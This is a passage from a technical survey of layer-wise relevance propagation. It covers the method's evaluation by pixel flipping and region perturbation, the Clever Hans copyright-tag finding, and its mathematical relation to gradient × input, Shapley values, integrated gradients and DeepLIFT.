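The score is first split among the visual words, and how well this works depends on the kernel. Some kernels are sum-decomposable, which means that they are a sum of separate comparisons, one per word. An example is the histogram intersection kernel, which adds up the smaller of the two entries for each word. The classifier is then additive in the sense of Poulin and colleagues, and the split is exact:

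$$R_d = \frac{b}{V} + \sum_i c_i \min(x_{i,d},\, x_d).$$

Here $V$ is the number of visual words. Suppose an image has the entries 0.7 and 0.3 for two visual words. The classifier has no bias and two stored examples, (0.6, 0.4) with weight 1 and (0.2, 0.8) with weight −1. Word 1 receives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and word 2 receives 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. These contributions sum to the classifier's score of 0.4.

The Gaussian and $\chi^2$ kernels that Bach and colleagues use cannot be split into a separate term for each word. Both apply an exponential to a sum over all words, so each word's effect depends on the others. For these kernels, they use the Taylor expansion around a root, and the words' relevances add up to the score only approximately.

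Next, the rule divides each word's relevance among the patches in proportion to how strongly they matched the word. If word 1 has a relevance of 0.4 and two patches contributed 0.6 and 0.2 to it, they receive 0.3 and 0.1. A word that occurs nowhere in the image can still have relevance, because the kernel may compare the image with training examples that contain the word, and its absence then affects the score. No particular patch is responsible for an absence, so the rule spreads this relevance equally over all patches.

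Finally, the method divides each patch's relevance equally among the pixels it covers, then adds up each pixel's shares from all the patches that overlap it. An equal split is the only option here that assumes nothing about the inside of a patch, but it limits the heatmap's resolution to roughly the patch size. The steps from words to patches and from patches to pixels conserve the total relevance for any kernel, so any gap between the summed heatmap and the score comes from the Taylor approximation at the top.

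## First tests on images and text, 2015–2019

Conservation alone doesn't determine which propagation rule to use, so choosing one requires other evidence. From 2015, the inventors of LRP looked for that evidence mainly by changing the parts of an input with the highest relevance and recording how the output changed. They also used heatmaps to look for flaws in classifiers, then edited images to check whether the suspected flaws were real.

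### Handwritten digits

Bach and colleagues ran their most detailed tests on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Because MNIST has only ten classes, a person can judge the evidence against a class as well as the evidence for it. For example, a vertical bar suggests a 1, and so does empty space where a 7 would have its horizontal bar.

The first network had two hidden layers of 400 neurons and classified 98.25 percent of the test digits correctly. Bach and colleagues computed heatmaps for the correct class and for wrong ones. For an image of a 2, the heatmap for class 6 has positive relevance in the lower part of the digit and stronger negative relevance along the upper arc, which a 6 does not have. They also counted how often each class of training digit had ink at each pixel. When a digit overlapped pixels where another class typically had ink, those pixels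 often had positive relevance for that class. This overlap makes the heatmaps plausible, but the check compares them with the training data, not with measurements of the network.

The later networks had three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons each. Bach and colleagues shifted the training digits by up to four pixels so that the networks had to learn shapes instead of positions. They coded black pixels as 1 and white pixels as −1 instead of 0, so blank areas could count as evidence. In images of a 4, the gap at the top received strong positive relevance for "4" and negative relevance for "9", because a 9 would have a stroke there to close the loop. ReLU networks and hyperbolic tangent networks gave similar heatmaps.

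### Pixel flipping

A heatmap that looks sensible to a person may still misrepresent the network. Bach and colleagues therefore flipped pixels from black to white or white to black, in an order based on their relevances, and recorded how the prediction changed as the number of flips grew.

| Pixels flipped first | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
| Highest relevance for the correct class | The correct class falls sharply, and another class eventually wins |
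| Highest relevance, blank pixels only | The correct class falls fast, and a 3 turns into an 8 |
| Relevance closest to zero | The correct class falls very slowly |
| Most negative relevance for a chosen wrong class | The correct class falls sharply, and the wrong class gains |

Flipping the negative pixels had uneven effects. At some intermediate number of flips, the network classified the 3s as 8s, but the score for "9" on images of a 4 rose only moderately because the flips produced a noisy blob on top of a stick. Bach and colleagues also concede that digits favour their method slightly, because networks learn the task well and what they learn may resemble what people look for more closely than it would in photographs.

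Bach and colleagues rejected object outlines as the standard for a correct heatmap because a network can also use pixels outside the object. By that standard, high relevance in the blank gap at the top of the 4 would be an error, but flipping high-relevance blank pixels lowers the score quickly, so the network does use them. Similarly, if a classifier recognises aeroplanes in photographs partly by the sky, a correct heatmap has to mark the sky, which would count as an error in an outline test.

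### Region perturbation in photographs

Flipping works on MNIST because nearly every pixel is either black or white. A photograph has no such obvious opposite, and no single replacement suits every image. A grey box hides a flower, as Bach and colleagues point out, but it does not hide a grey road. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, replaced regions with random noise instead. Their procedure has four steps:

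1. Divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by the heatmap.
2. Replace every pixel in the top-ranked square with a random value and record the new score.
3. Do the same with the next square, keeping the earlier changes, until 100 squares (15.7 percent of the image) are noise.
4. Repeat the whole process ten times with new random values and average the results.

A good ranking makes the score fall early. To capture this in one number, Samek and colleagues use the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average drop over all steps:

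$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right),$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements and $L$ is the number of replacements. They then average over all images. Suppose the score starts at 10 and three replacements bring it to 7, 5 and 4. The drops are 0, 3, 5 and 6, and their average is 3.5. Another ranking might bring the score to 9, 8 and 4. It ends at the same point, but its average drop is only 2.25.

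The comparison used 5,040 images from each of three collections, ImageNet and the scene collections SUN397 and MIT Places. Samek and colleagues used two networks that other researchers had trained, without changing them. LRP had the largest area on all three collections, and the ε-rule did slightly better than the αβ-rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$. Deconvolution came next and clearly beat a random order. The gradient maps did worst. They fell below the random order on SUN397, although the same network's gradient maps were at first better than random on MIT Places, the collection used to train it.

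All five authors had also worked on the original LRP paper. They argue that the test did not favour their method, since it makes no use of conservation. But the test replaces whole regions, which puts gradient maps at a disadvantage because they measure sensitivity to small changes. Gradient maps also carry no sign, so a region that counts against the class can rank near the top, and replacing it with noise may raise the score.

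The AOPC depends only on the order of the regions. Squaring every relevance in a heatmap with no negative values would leave the order and the AOPC unchanged, but the shares would no longer add up to the prediction. The test can therefore support the claim that LRP finds important regions, but it cannot confirm that one region contributed twice as much as another.

Samek and colleagues also compared file sizes, reasoning that a good heatmap marks the relevant regions and little else. LRP heatmaps saved as JPEGs averaged 13 to 14 kilobytes, compared with 18 to 20 for deconvolution and 22 to 25 for gradients. File size is weaker evidence, because a blank heatmap would produce the smallest file.

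### Deleting words

A text classifier usually represents each word by a list of numbers, its word vector, and the word's relevance is the sum of the relevances of those numbers. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) computed relevances for each document's true class in a convolutional network, then deleted words by setting their vectors to zero. Accuracy fell when they deleted the words with the highest relevance first from documents the network had classified correctly, and rose when they started with the lowest relevance in documents it had classified wrongly.

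LRP did better than gradients and random deletion in both experiments. The second experiment shows why it is useful for relevance scores to have a sign. The words with the lowest LRP relevance are evidence against the true class, so deleting them helps the network predict that class. A low gradient score only means that the network is insensitive to the word, and deleting such words changed the accuracy less than deleting random ones.

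*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) describes a network that assigned a post from 20Newsgroup, a collection of online discussion posts, to the medical group. Gradients and LRP both picked out words such as "sickness" and "discomfort", but LRP also gave negative relevance to "astronaut" and "Shuttle", which point to the group about space. Deleting words in order of their scores again reduced accuracy more with LRP than with gradients.

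Deletion can also show differences between networks. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) compared three convolutional networks. The two whose filters covered more than one word at a time had similar deletion curves, and the third had a very different one. The researchers took this as weak evidence that the first two networks used combinations of words. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) applied the test to recurrent networks and found that a version of LRP that conserved relevance did slightly worse than the standard one.

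### A horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

The best-known result of these years came from comparing two image classifiers that recognised horses about equally well. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) made the comparison in *Analyzing Classifiers*, using PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. The first author, Sebastian Bach, published later papers as Sebastian Lapuschkin, and Fraunhofer HHI and TU Berlin list the 2016 conference version under that name.

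The two models were a neural network first trained on ImageNet and a Fisher vector classifier, which is related to the bag-of-words model but also records how an image's patches deviate from the typical patches in the classifier's vocabulary. The neural network had a much higher average precision on the whole benchmark, 72.12 percent against 59.99 percent. On horses the gap was small, 81.60 percent against 80.45 percent.

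The heatmaps showed the neural network's relevance on the horse, but almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance in the bottom-left corner of the picture, where there was a copyright tag. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing these tags. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, report that about a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures had one, and that these pictures came from one online collection.

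The heatmap indicated that the classifier relied on the tag but could not prove it, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the images. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's prediction hardly changed. They then added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow. The Fisher vector classifier had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it detected one in the edited version. These edits covered only a few pictures, but they changed exactly the feature the heatmap had highlighted, and the classifier's prediction changed each time as expected from the heatmap.

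The tag was an extreme case of a broader difference. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and a picture of a shipwreck on land produced strong evidence against "boat". To measure this reliance on context, *Analyzing Classifiers* divides the average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. The ratio was generally higher for the Fisher vector classifier, and highest for boats and aeroplanes. A high ratio means that the classifier relies heavily on context, not that the heatmap is wrong.

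Researchers call this behaviour the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans had learned to read his questioners' faces and failed when he could not see them. In machine learning, the term refers to a model that relies on an unintended cue in its training data.

### Networks that play video games

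Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied LRP to networks trained on Atari games. In a pinball game, the heatmaps of a well-trained network did not highlight the flippers. The network scored by nudging the table to move the ball back and forth over a switch without triggering the tilt penalty.

For Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, the researchers followed six training runs, saved each network at 200 stages, and computed heatmaps for the same recorded frames at every stage. Relevance concentrated first on the ball and a little later on the paddle. After about 50 stages, it increased on the tunnels at the sides of the wall, through which the ball can reach the valuable bricks at the top. The networks had begun trying to dig these tunnels after roughly 40 stages, so the change in relevance matched the change in play fairly well. Gradient maps gave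 no weight to the tunnels at any stage.

### Grouping heatmaps across a dataset

Finding the copyright tag required looking at individual heatmaps, which is impractical for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heatmaps of one class so that a person only has to inspect a few from each group.

The method computes an LRP heatmap for every image and shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, here 20 by 20 cells. It then links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, the ones with the most similar pattern. Let $W$ be the table of links, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be a diagonal table with each heatmap's number of links. Then $L = D - W$ has one eigenvalue of zero for each group with no links to the others. Four heatmaps that form two separate pairs, for example, have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2.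 Real groups usually have some links between them, so to count them one looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of $L$ that allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, the jumps came after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The analysis identified four strategies:

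- a horse with its rider
- a copyright tag in upright pictures
- a copyright tag in wide pictures
- hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions

The neural network's heatmaps formed only one clear group, and so did the photographs. Grouping the photographs would therefore not have exposed the tag. Shrinking the heatmaps to 5 by 5, 10 by 10 or 50 by 50 cells gave similar results.

SpRAy also exposed a flaw in the neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so they had extended each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually added a strip of plain blue sky, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

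Comparing the two models' accuracy would have led to birds, dogs and sheep, where the Fisher vector classifier was much worse, rather than to the horses, boats and aeroplanes that SpRAy identified. A person still has to decide whether a group found by SpRAy reflects a shortcut or a legitimate variety of the object. SpRAy also compares heatmaps cell by cell, which is probably why one kind of tag produced two groups. A shortcut that appears in a different place in every picture might not form a group.

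### The objection to altered inputs

Perturbation tests are based on the assumption that the output falls because the network has lost information, but it may instead fall because a photograph with squares of noise resembles nothing in the training data. In the digit test, flipping blank pixels also adds ink, so when a 3 turns into an 8, some of the fall in the score for "3" comes from the new strokes.

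Samek and colleagues compared every method with a random order that added the same amount of noise to the image, so the amount of noise alone cannot explain why LRP did better. The position of the noise still might, because squares packed together on one object may create different false shapes from squares scattered over the whole picture. For Fisher vectors, *Analyzing Classifiers* drew replacement patches from a statistical model of the training patches, so each replacement was plausible by itself, although the whole altered image might not be. In that test, the ε-rule with an $\varepsilon$ of 100 gave the best heatmaps, even though it violates conservation.

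Sara Hooker and colleagues gave a more radical reply in 2019 by removing the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, then training a new network on the altered data. Because the new network was trained on images with gaps, a fall in its accuracy indicates that the missing pixels held information about the class. But the test now measures a different network from the one the heatmap explained. If the horse classifier were retrained on images without the copyright tags, it could learn to rely more on the hurdles and keep much of its accuracy. The heatmap would then appear to have marked something unimportant, even though the original classifier depended on the tag.

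Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, still describe perturbation as the common way to assess explanations of language models and list the AOPC among the standard measures. They also repeat the objection that removing words outright can produce inputs unlike the training data. One newer remedy keeps or removes each word at random, with a probability that depends on its score.

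Huang and Chan show that this remedy is also biased. If one method's scores average 0.2 and another's 0.6, a ten-word text keeps two words on average under the first method and six under the second. The second method may look better only because more of the text is left. Their correction raises each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45, and their square roots, 0.9 and 0.3, average 0.6. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but each random draw still sets whole word vectors to zero, so the network receives texts with gaps. Tests on data built to have a known answer avoid this problem because they do not need to alter the input.

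## Comparison with gradients, Shapley values and removal, from 2016

LRP did better than maps of the gradient's size in the early perturbation tests. But in 2016, researchers showed that in ReLU networks the plain rule gives the same scores as gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's value by the derivative of the output with respect to it. Any software that trains neural networks can already compute this product, so it was no longer clear what LRP added. Meanwhile, other researchers proposed standards that don't use a propagation rule, such as removing features or averaging gradients along a path. These don't always agree with LRP or with one another.

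### Why the plain rule equals gradient × input

Take a ReLU network without biases. Suppose that in some layer the relevance of every neuron $j$ is its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation:

$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}.$$

This is true at the output neuron, where the activation is $f$ and the derivative is 1. The plain rule then sends neuron $i$ in the layer below the message

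$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\; a_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}.$$

If neuron $j$ is active, the ReLU leaves its pre-activation unchanged, so $a_j = z_j$ and the two cancel. If it is inactive, it has no relevance and sends nothing. Adding up the messages that reach neuron $i$ gives

$$R_i = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}.$$

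The last step uses the chain rule, because a ReLU has slope 1 when active and 0 when inactive. The same form therefore holds in every layer down to the inputs, except where a pre-activation is exactly zero and the derivative doesn't exist.

In the two-input network, the derivatives at (1, 2) are 3·2 + 2·(−1) = 4 and 3·(−0.5) + 2·1.5 = 1.5. Multiplying them by the inputs gives (4, 3), the same relevances as the plain rule.

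Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues published a proof in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016). It also covers max-pooling, where both methods pass everything to the largest input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, also credits *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016), by Kindermans, Klaus-Robert Müller and colleagues. Müller also co-invented LRP.

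### Biases and other activation functions

The equality still holds in a network with biases if the denominator includes the bias, because $a_j$ and $z_j$ cancel as before. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) uses this version of the rule. Leaving the bias out of the denominator makes the relevances add up to the score again but breaks the equality, because each active neuron then multiplies its messages by $z_j/(z_j - b_j)$ instead of 1.

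For activation functions other than the ReLU, $a_j/z_j$ does not cancel and leaves the ratio $g(z_j)/z_j$. Ancona and colleagues used this to rewrite the ε-rule, for a negligible $\varepsilon$, as a modified gradient. An ordinary derivative is a sum over all paths from the input to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights and of the slopes $g'(z)$ of its neurons. The ε-rule replaces each slope:

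$$R_d = x_d \sum_{\text{paths from } d}\ \prod w\ \prod \frac{g(z)}{z}.$$

Software that computes gradients can therefore compute the ε-rule with a few changed lines of code. A larger $\varepsilon$ dampens the messages and makes the ε-rule's results differ more from gradient × input.

For the hyperbolic tangent, $g(z)/z$ is the average slope between 0 and $z$. At $z = 2$ it is 0.48, while the slope is only 0.07. The plain rule therefore passes relevance through neurons that have almost reached their maximum, where gradient × input passes very little. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, equals 0.5 at zero, so at $z = 0.01$ the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule failed on networks with sigmoids, concentrating the scores on a few features, and they suspect this ratio is the cause.

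### The noise of gradients and the proponents' answer

In a deep ReLU network, the plain rule has the same weaknesses as the gradient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes gradient shattering, in which a deep network's gradients vary between inputs almost like white noise, and more so with greater depth. On Inception V3, a deep classifier of photographs, Ancona and colleagues found that all the gradient-based methods they tested, including the ε-rule, produced grainy heatmaps and were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

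Because of this equality, gradient × input would have ranked the regions for a ReLU network in the early perturbation tests almost exactly as the ε-rule did, provided $\varepsilon$ was small. Some of LRP's lead over the gradient maps may therefore have come simply from keeping the sign and multiplying by the input.

LRP's proponents have given two answers. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that LRP avoids both shattering and sudden jumps in the explanation because it does not rely on gradients. That cannot be true of the plain rule in a ReLU network, where the scores are identical to gradient × input. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* accepts that LRP can be seen as a modified gradient but argues that it smooths the gradient inside the network. LRP needs only one backward pass to do this, whereas other methods average the gradient over many noisy copies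 of the input.

This second answer is plausible, but it depends on rules other than the plain one. In the two-input network, the αβ-rule gives (3, 4) or (2, 5), depending on $\alpha$, so it is a different method. Samek and colleagues used it with $\alpha = 2$ for the scooter heatmap they found much less noisy than the sensitivity map.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) provides a newer comparison. It measures, among other things, how much a heatmap can change when the input changes slightly. On this measure, where lower is better, the plain gradient scored 1.45, the ε-rule with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ scored 1.25, and a composite, which assigns different rules to different layers, scored 0.63. The highest-scoring pixel was on the target object in 56 percent of cases for the gradient, 78 percent for the ε-rule and 84 percent for the composite. The ε-rule located objects much better than the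 gradient but was nearly as unstable. The gradient was not multiplied by the input, so the comparison does not show how much of the ε-rule's advantage comes from that multiplication.

Some descriptions of LRP still don't distinguish between its rules. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) contrasts LRP, which redistributes the prediction itself, with methods that send local sensitivities backward. But the two procedures produce the same numbers when LRP uses the plain rule in a ReLU network.

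### Removing one feature

A more direct way to score a feature is to remove it and run the network again. The leave-one-out score is the resulting change in the output:

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, the two-input network's output falls from 7 to 6 whichever input is removed. The scores are (1, 1).

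*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) judges LRP against leave-one-out scores because they depend only on the network's outputs. In a purely linear network, LRP and leave-one-out agree. But leave-one-out needs one run per feature, or 50,176 runs to score every pixel of a 224-by-224 image. It also gives low scores to features that can stand in for each other. In the example, either input alone produces an output of 6, so removing one lowers the output only slightly, and the scores add up to only 2.

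### Shapley values

Shapley values take this overlap into account by adding features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each feature adds. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and let $d$ be the number of features. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

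The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. With absent features set to zero, the two-input network outputs 0 with no inputs, 6 with either one and 7 with both. Whichever input comes first adds 6 and the other adds 1, so each adds 3.5 on average. The scores add up to 7 because the output goes from 0 to 7 in every order.

Calculating Shapley values exactly for $d$ features requires $2^d$ outputs, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes as generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. The result also depends on how one handles absent features. One can replace an absent feature with zero or with values from other data, or average the output over inputs that share the remaining features. These choices can give different scores when features are correlated.

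### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which average the derivative along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t\,(x - x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

The method adds up the changes in $f$ along the line, so the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice it takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

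Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the two-input network scores of (4, 3) for the input (1, 2). Both hidden neurons are active along the whole line from zero to the input, so the derivatives stay at 4 and 1.5. The derivatives also stay constant along this line in any other ReLU network without biases, because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every activation by that number and never switches a neuron on or off. Integrated gradients from zero therefore equal both gradient × input and the plain rule in such networks.

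### Why equal sums leave the shares open

| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Gradient × input, or plain rule | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Requiring the contributions to add up to the output still leaves one free choice when a network has two inputs. In a network where each input produces 6 on its own but the two produce only 7 together, 5 of the combined 12 is overlap. Shapley values divide the overlap equally, subtracting 2.5 from each input's 6, while leave-one-out subtracts the full 5 from both. Integrated gradients use the slopes of the output along a line on which both inputs grow together, so they never run the network with one input missing.

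The same disagreement arises for the function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. For the input (3, 2), the Shapley values are (1, 1) and integrated gradients give (0, 2), the two answers that seemed reasonable earlier. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this function at (1, 3) and call the choice between the methods "somewhat subjective".

Ancona and colleagues made the conflict precise by defining Sensitivity-$n$, which requires the scores of every set of $n$ features to add up to the change in output when the whole set is removed. In the two-input network, $n = 1$ requires the scores (1, 1), while $n = 2$ requires a sum of 7, so no pair of scores satisfies both. They prove that the methods they compare, including the ε-rule and integrated gradients, have the property for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly.

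They then measured how closely each method came to it, using 100 random sets of features for each set size and about a thousand inputs per dataset. Leave-one-out best predicted the effect of removing a few features, but its accuracy declined steadily as the sets grew. They recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (described below) or LRP for capturing the joint effect of many features. So leave-one-out is a good standard for claims about single features, but low agreement with it does not prove a decomposition wrong.

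### DeepLIFT and the reference input

Gradients miss an input's contribution where a function has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient × input gives $x$, the only feature, a score of 0. The plain LRP rule also gives it 0, because the hidden neuron is off and gets no relevance, and the whole score of 1 goes to the output neuron's bias. Sundararajan and colleagues' claim that LRP avoids this problem by using a baseline therefore does not hold for the plain rule here.

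DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues presented in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), solves the problem with a reference input. The user runs the network on both the reference and the actual input. DeepLIFT then explains the difference between the two scores, dividing it according to how much each weighted activation changed:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} - \bar z_{ij}}{\sum_h (z_{hj} - \bar z_{hj})}\,R_j.$$

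The bars mark values from the reference run. Biases are the same in both runs, so they cancel and receive none of the score. In the example with a reference of 0, the hidden neuron falls from 1 to 0 and the output rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT gives $x$ the full score of 1.

DeepLIFT reduces to the plain rule when the reference input is zero, the network has no biases and its activation function passes through zero, because every reference activation is then zero. DeepLIFT thus makes explicit a choice of reference that is implicit in the plain rule. Other references give different contributions. With (1, 0) as the reference, the two-input network's score rises from 6 to 7, and DeepLIFT assigns the whole increase to input 2 and none to input 1.

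Shrikumar and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with gradient × input instead of LRP, because they knew of no LRP software for graphics processors. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence about LRP rules that are not equivalent to gradient × input.

### The class of additive methods

In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee placed LRP, DeepLIFT and Shapley values in one class, additive feature attribution. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* sets out, each method in the class explains a prediction with a linear function

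$$e(s) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Belonging to this class means little by itself, since any list of scores can be written this way. Lundberg and Lee's theorem adds three requirements:

- **Local accuracy:** the scores and the constant $\phi_0$ add up to the prediction.
- **Missingness:** an absent feature gets a score of zero.
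- **Consistency:** if a feature adds at least as much to every set of other features in one model as in another, its score in the first model must not be lower.

Once one has decided how to compute the output for a set of present features, only the Shapley values meet all three.

The plain rule violates consistency. Suppose the hidden neurons of the two-input network are changed to $\max(0, -x_1 + x_2)$ and $\max(0, 3x_1 - 0.5x_2)$, with the output weights still 3 and 2. Like the original, the new network outputs 7 for (1, 2), 6 if either input is set to zero and 0 if both are. Consistency therefore requires input 1 to have the same score in both networks, but the plain rule gives it 4 in the original and 3 in the new one.

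Whether this is a fault depends on which behaviour an explanation should cover. The networks agree when each input is either fully present or absent, but differ in between. At (1, 1), the original outputs 5.5 and the new one 5. Integrated gradients also give input 1 different scores in the two networks, because they depend on those intermediate points.

### Two networks that compute the same function

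Sundararajan and colleagues raised a different objection, that LRP violates their axiom of implementation invariance. The axiom requires two networks with the same output for every input to have the same explanation. Otherwise, they argue, scores could change just because training ended at different weights for the same function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives a similar reason for the axiom, that the scores might otherwise carry information about the network's architecture.

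Their counterexample consists of two small networks:

$$A = \max\bigl(0,\ \max(0,x_1) - \max(0,x_2) - 1\bigr),$$
$$B = \max\bigl(0,\ \max(0,x_1 - 1) - \max(0,x_2)\bigr).$$

The inner parts differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, and there both networks output zero. At (3, 1) both output 1. Working through the rules gives the following scores:

| Method | Network A | Network B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
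| Plain rule, bias left out of the denominator | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| Plain rule, bias in the denominator | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT from zero | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1 |

The objection thus applies to only one version of the plain rule. With the bias in the denominator, the rule equals gradient × input, which depends only on the function, but the scores add up to twice the output. If the bias is left out, the scores add up to the output but no longer depend only on the function.

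The αβ-rule violates the axiom even without biases. A network can compute $\max(0,x_1) + \max(0,x_2)$ with two hidden neurons, or with three as $\max(0,2x_1) - \max(0,x_1) + \max(0,x_2)$. At (1, 1) both networks output 2, but with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the inputs receive relevance (1, 1) in the first network and (4/3, 2/3) in the second. The rule ignores the negative term, so nothing offsets the extra relevance that $x_1$ gets from the doubled weight. A later paper by You and colleagues found violations in LRP's rules for the attention layers of transformers.

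Integrated gradients satisfy the axiom, but they are not the only acceptable method. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. They also note that averaging over several paths can satisfy the same axioms, and Shapley values are one such average. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) repeats this qualification.

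### The axioms in the 2026 taxonomy

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* checks 27 methods against nine axioms. Its matrix lists LRP as satisfying completeness (scores that add up to the prediction), linearity and continuity. It lists implementation invariance as conditional and consistency as not satisfied.

Several of the taxonomy's statements about LRP need correcting. One table lists LRP as implementation invariant under "standard rules", and an appendix adds that the network must have no biases. As the examples above show, the plain rule with the bias in the denominator is invariant even in ReLU networks that have biases, and the αβ-rule, which dates from the original paper, can fail to be invariant in networks that have none. The taxonomy also says, citing Ancona and colleagues, that the ε-rule stops being equal to gradient × input when a network has biases. Their theorem has no such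 condition for ReLU networks. They require a network without biases for a different result, the equality of the ε-rule and DeepLIFT. Finally, the taxonomy credits LRP with continuity, but Gibaru and Nyiri proved that the plain rule jumps when a ReLU neuron switches on or off.

### Explaining the mechanism instead of the function

A defender of LRP can reply that implementation invariance is the wrong requirement, because two networks may reach the same output by different steps, and an explanation of those steps ought to differ. Networks A and B lend this some support, since their scores differ because of where each network subtracts the constant 1. B subtracts it from the first input alone, so that input's score takes the whole reduction (3 − 1 = 2). A subtracts it after combining the two inputs, so the rule divides the reduction between them.

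The reply works less well for the network with three hidden neurons. The extra neuron cancels half of the doubled signal from $x_1$, so each input still adds 1 to the output. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give (1, 1). Relevance scores of 4/3 and 2/3 misstate these contributions. They do not describe the mechanism either, since a reader could not infer from them that two neurons partly cancel. An input's relevance is a total over all the paths that lead to it, and many mechanisms can produce the same total.

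Some changes to a network also leave all its outputs the same. For example, batch normalisation rescales a layer's signals, and after training one can merge this step into the neighbouring weights. You and colleagues cite earlier work showing that LRP's scores can depend on such layers. A user learns nothing from this difference in scores about how the network reached its prediction.

The reply is stronger for hidden neurons. In the two-input network, their relevances are 3 and 4, and these describe steps that another network with the same outputs might not have. Implementation invariance compares the scores of input features, so it does not apply to the relevances of hidden neurons.

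## Choosing a rule for each layer, 2015–2026

Many propagation rules satisfy conservation, and the comparisons with gradients, Shapley values and removal did not show which to use. Some researchers have tried to derive the right rule from a mathematical principle, while others have tested rules in different layers of a network and kept the combinations that produced the best heatmaps.

LRP's inventors published the first derivation of its rules a few months after the original paper. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) acknowledged that the choice among the original rules had been mainly heuristic and set out to give that choice a theoretical basis.

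### Expanding one neuron at a time

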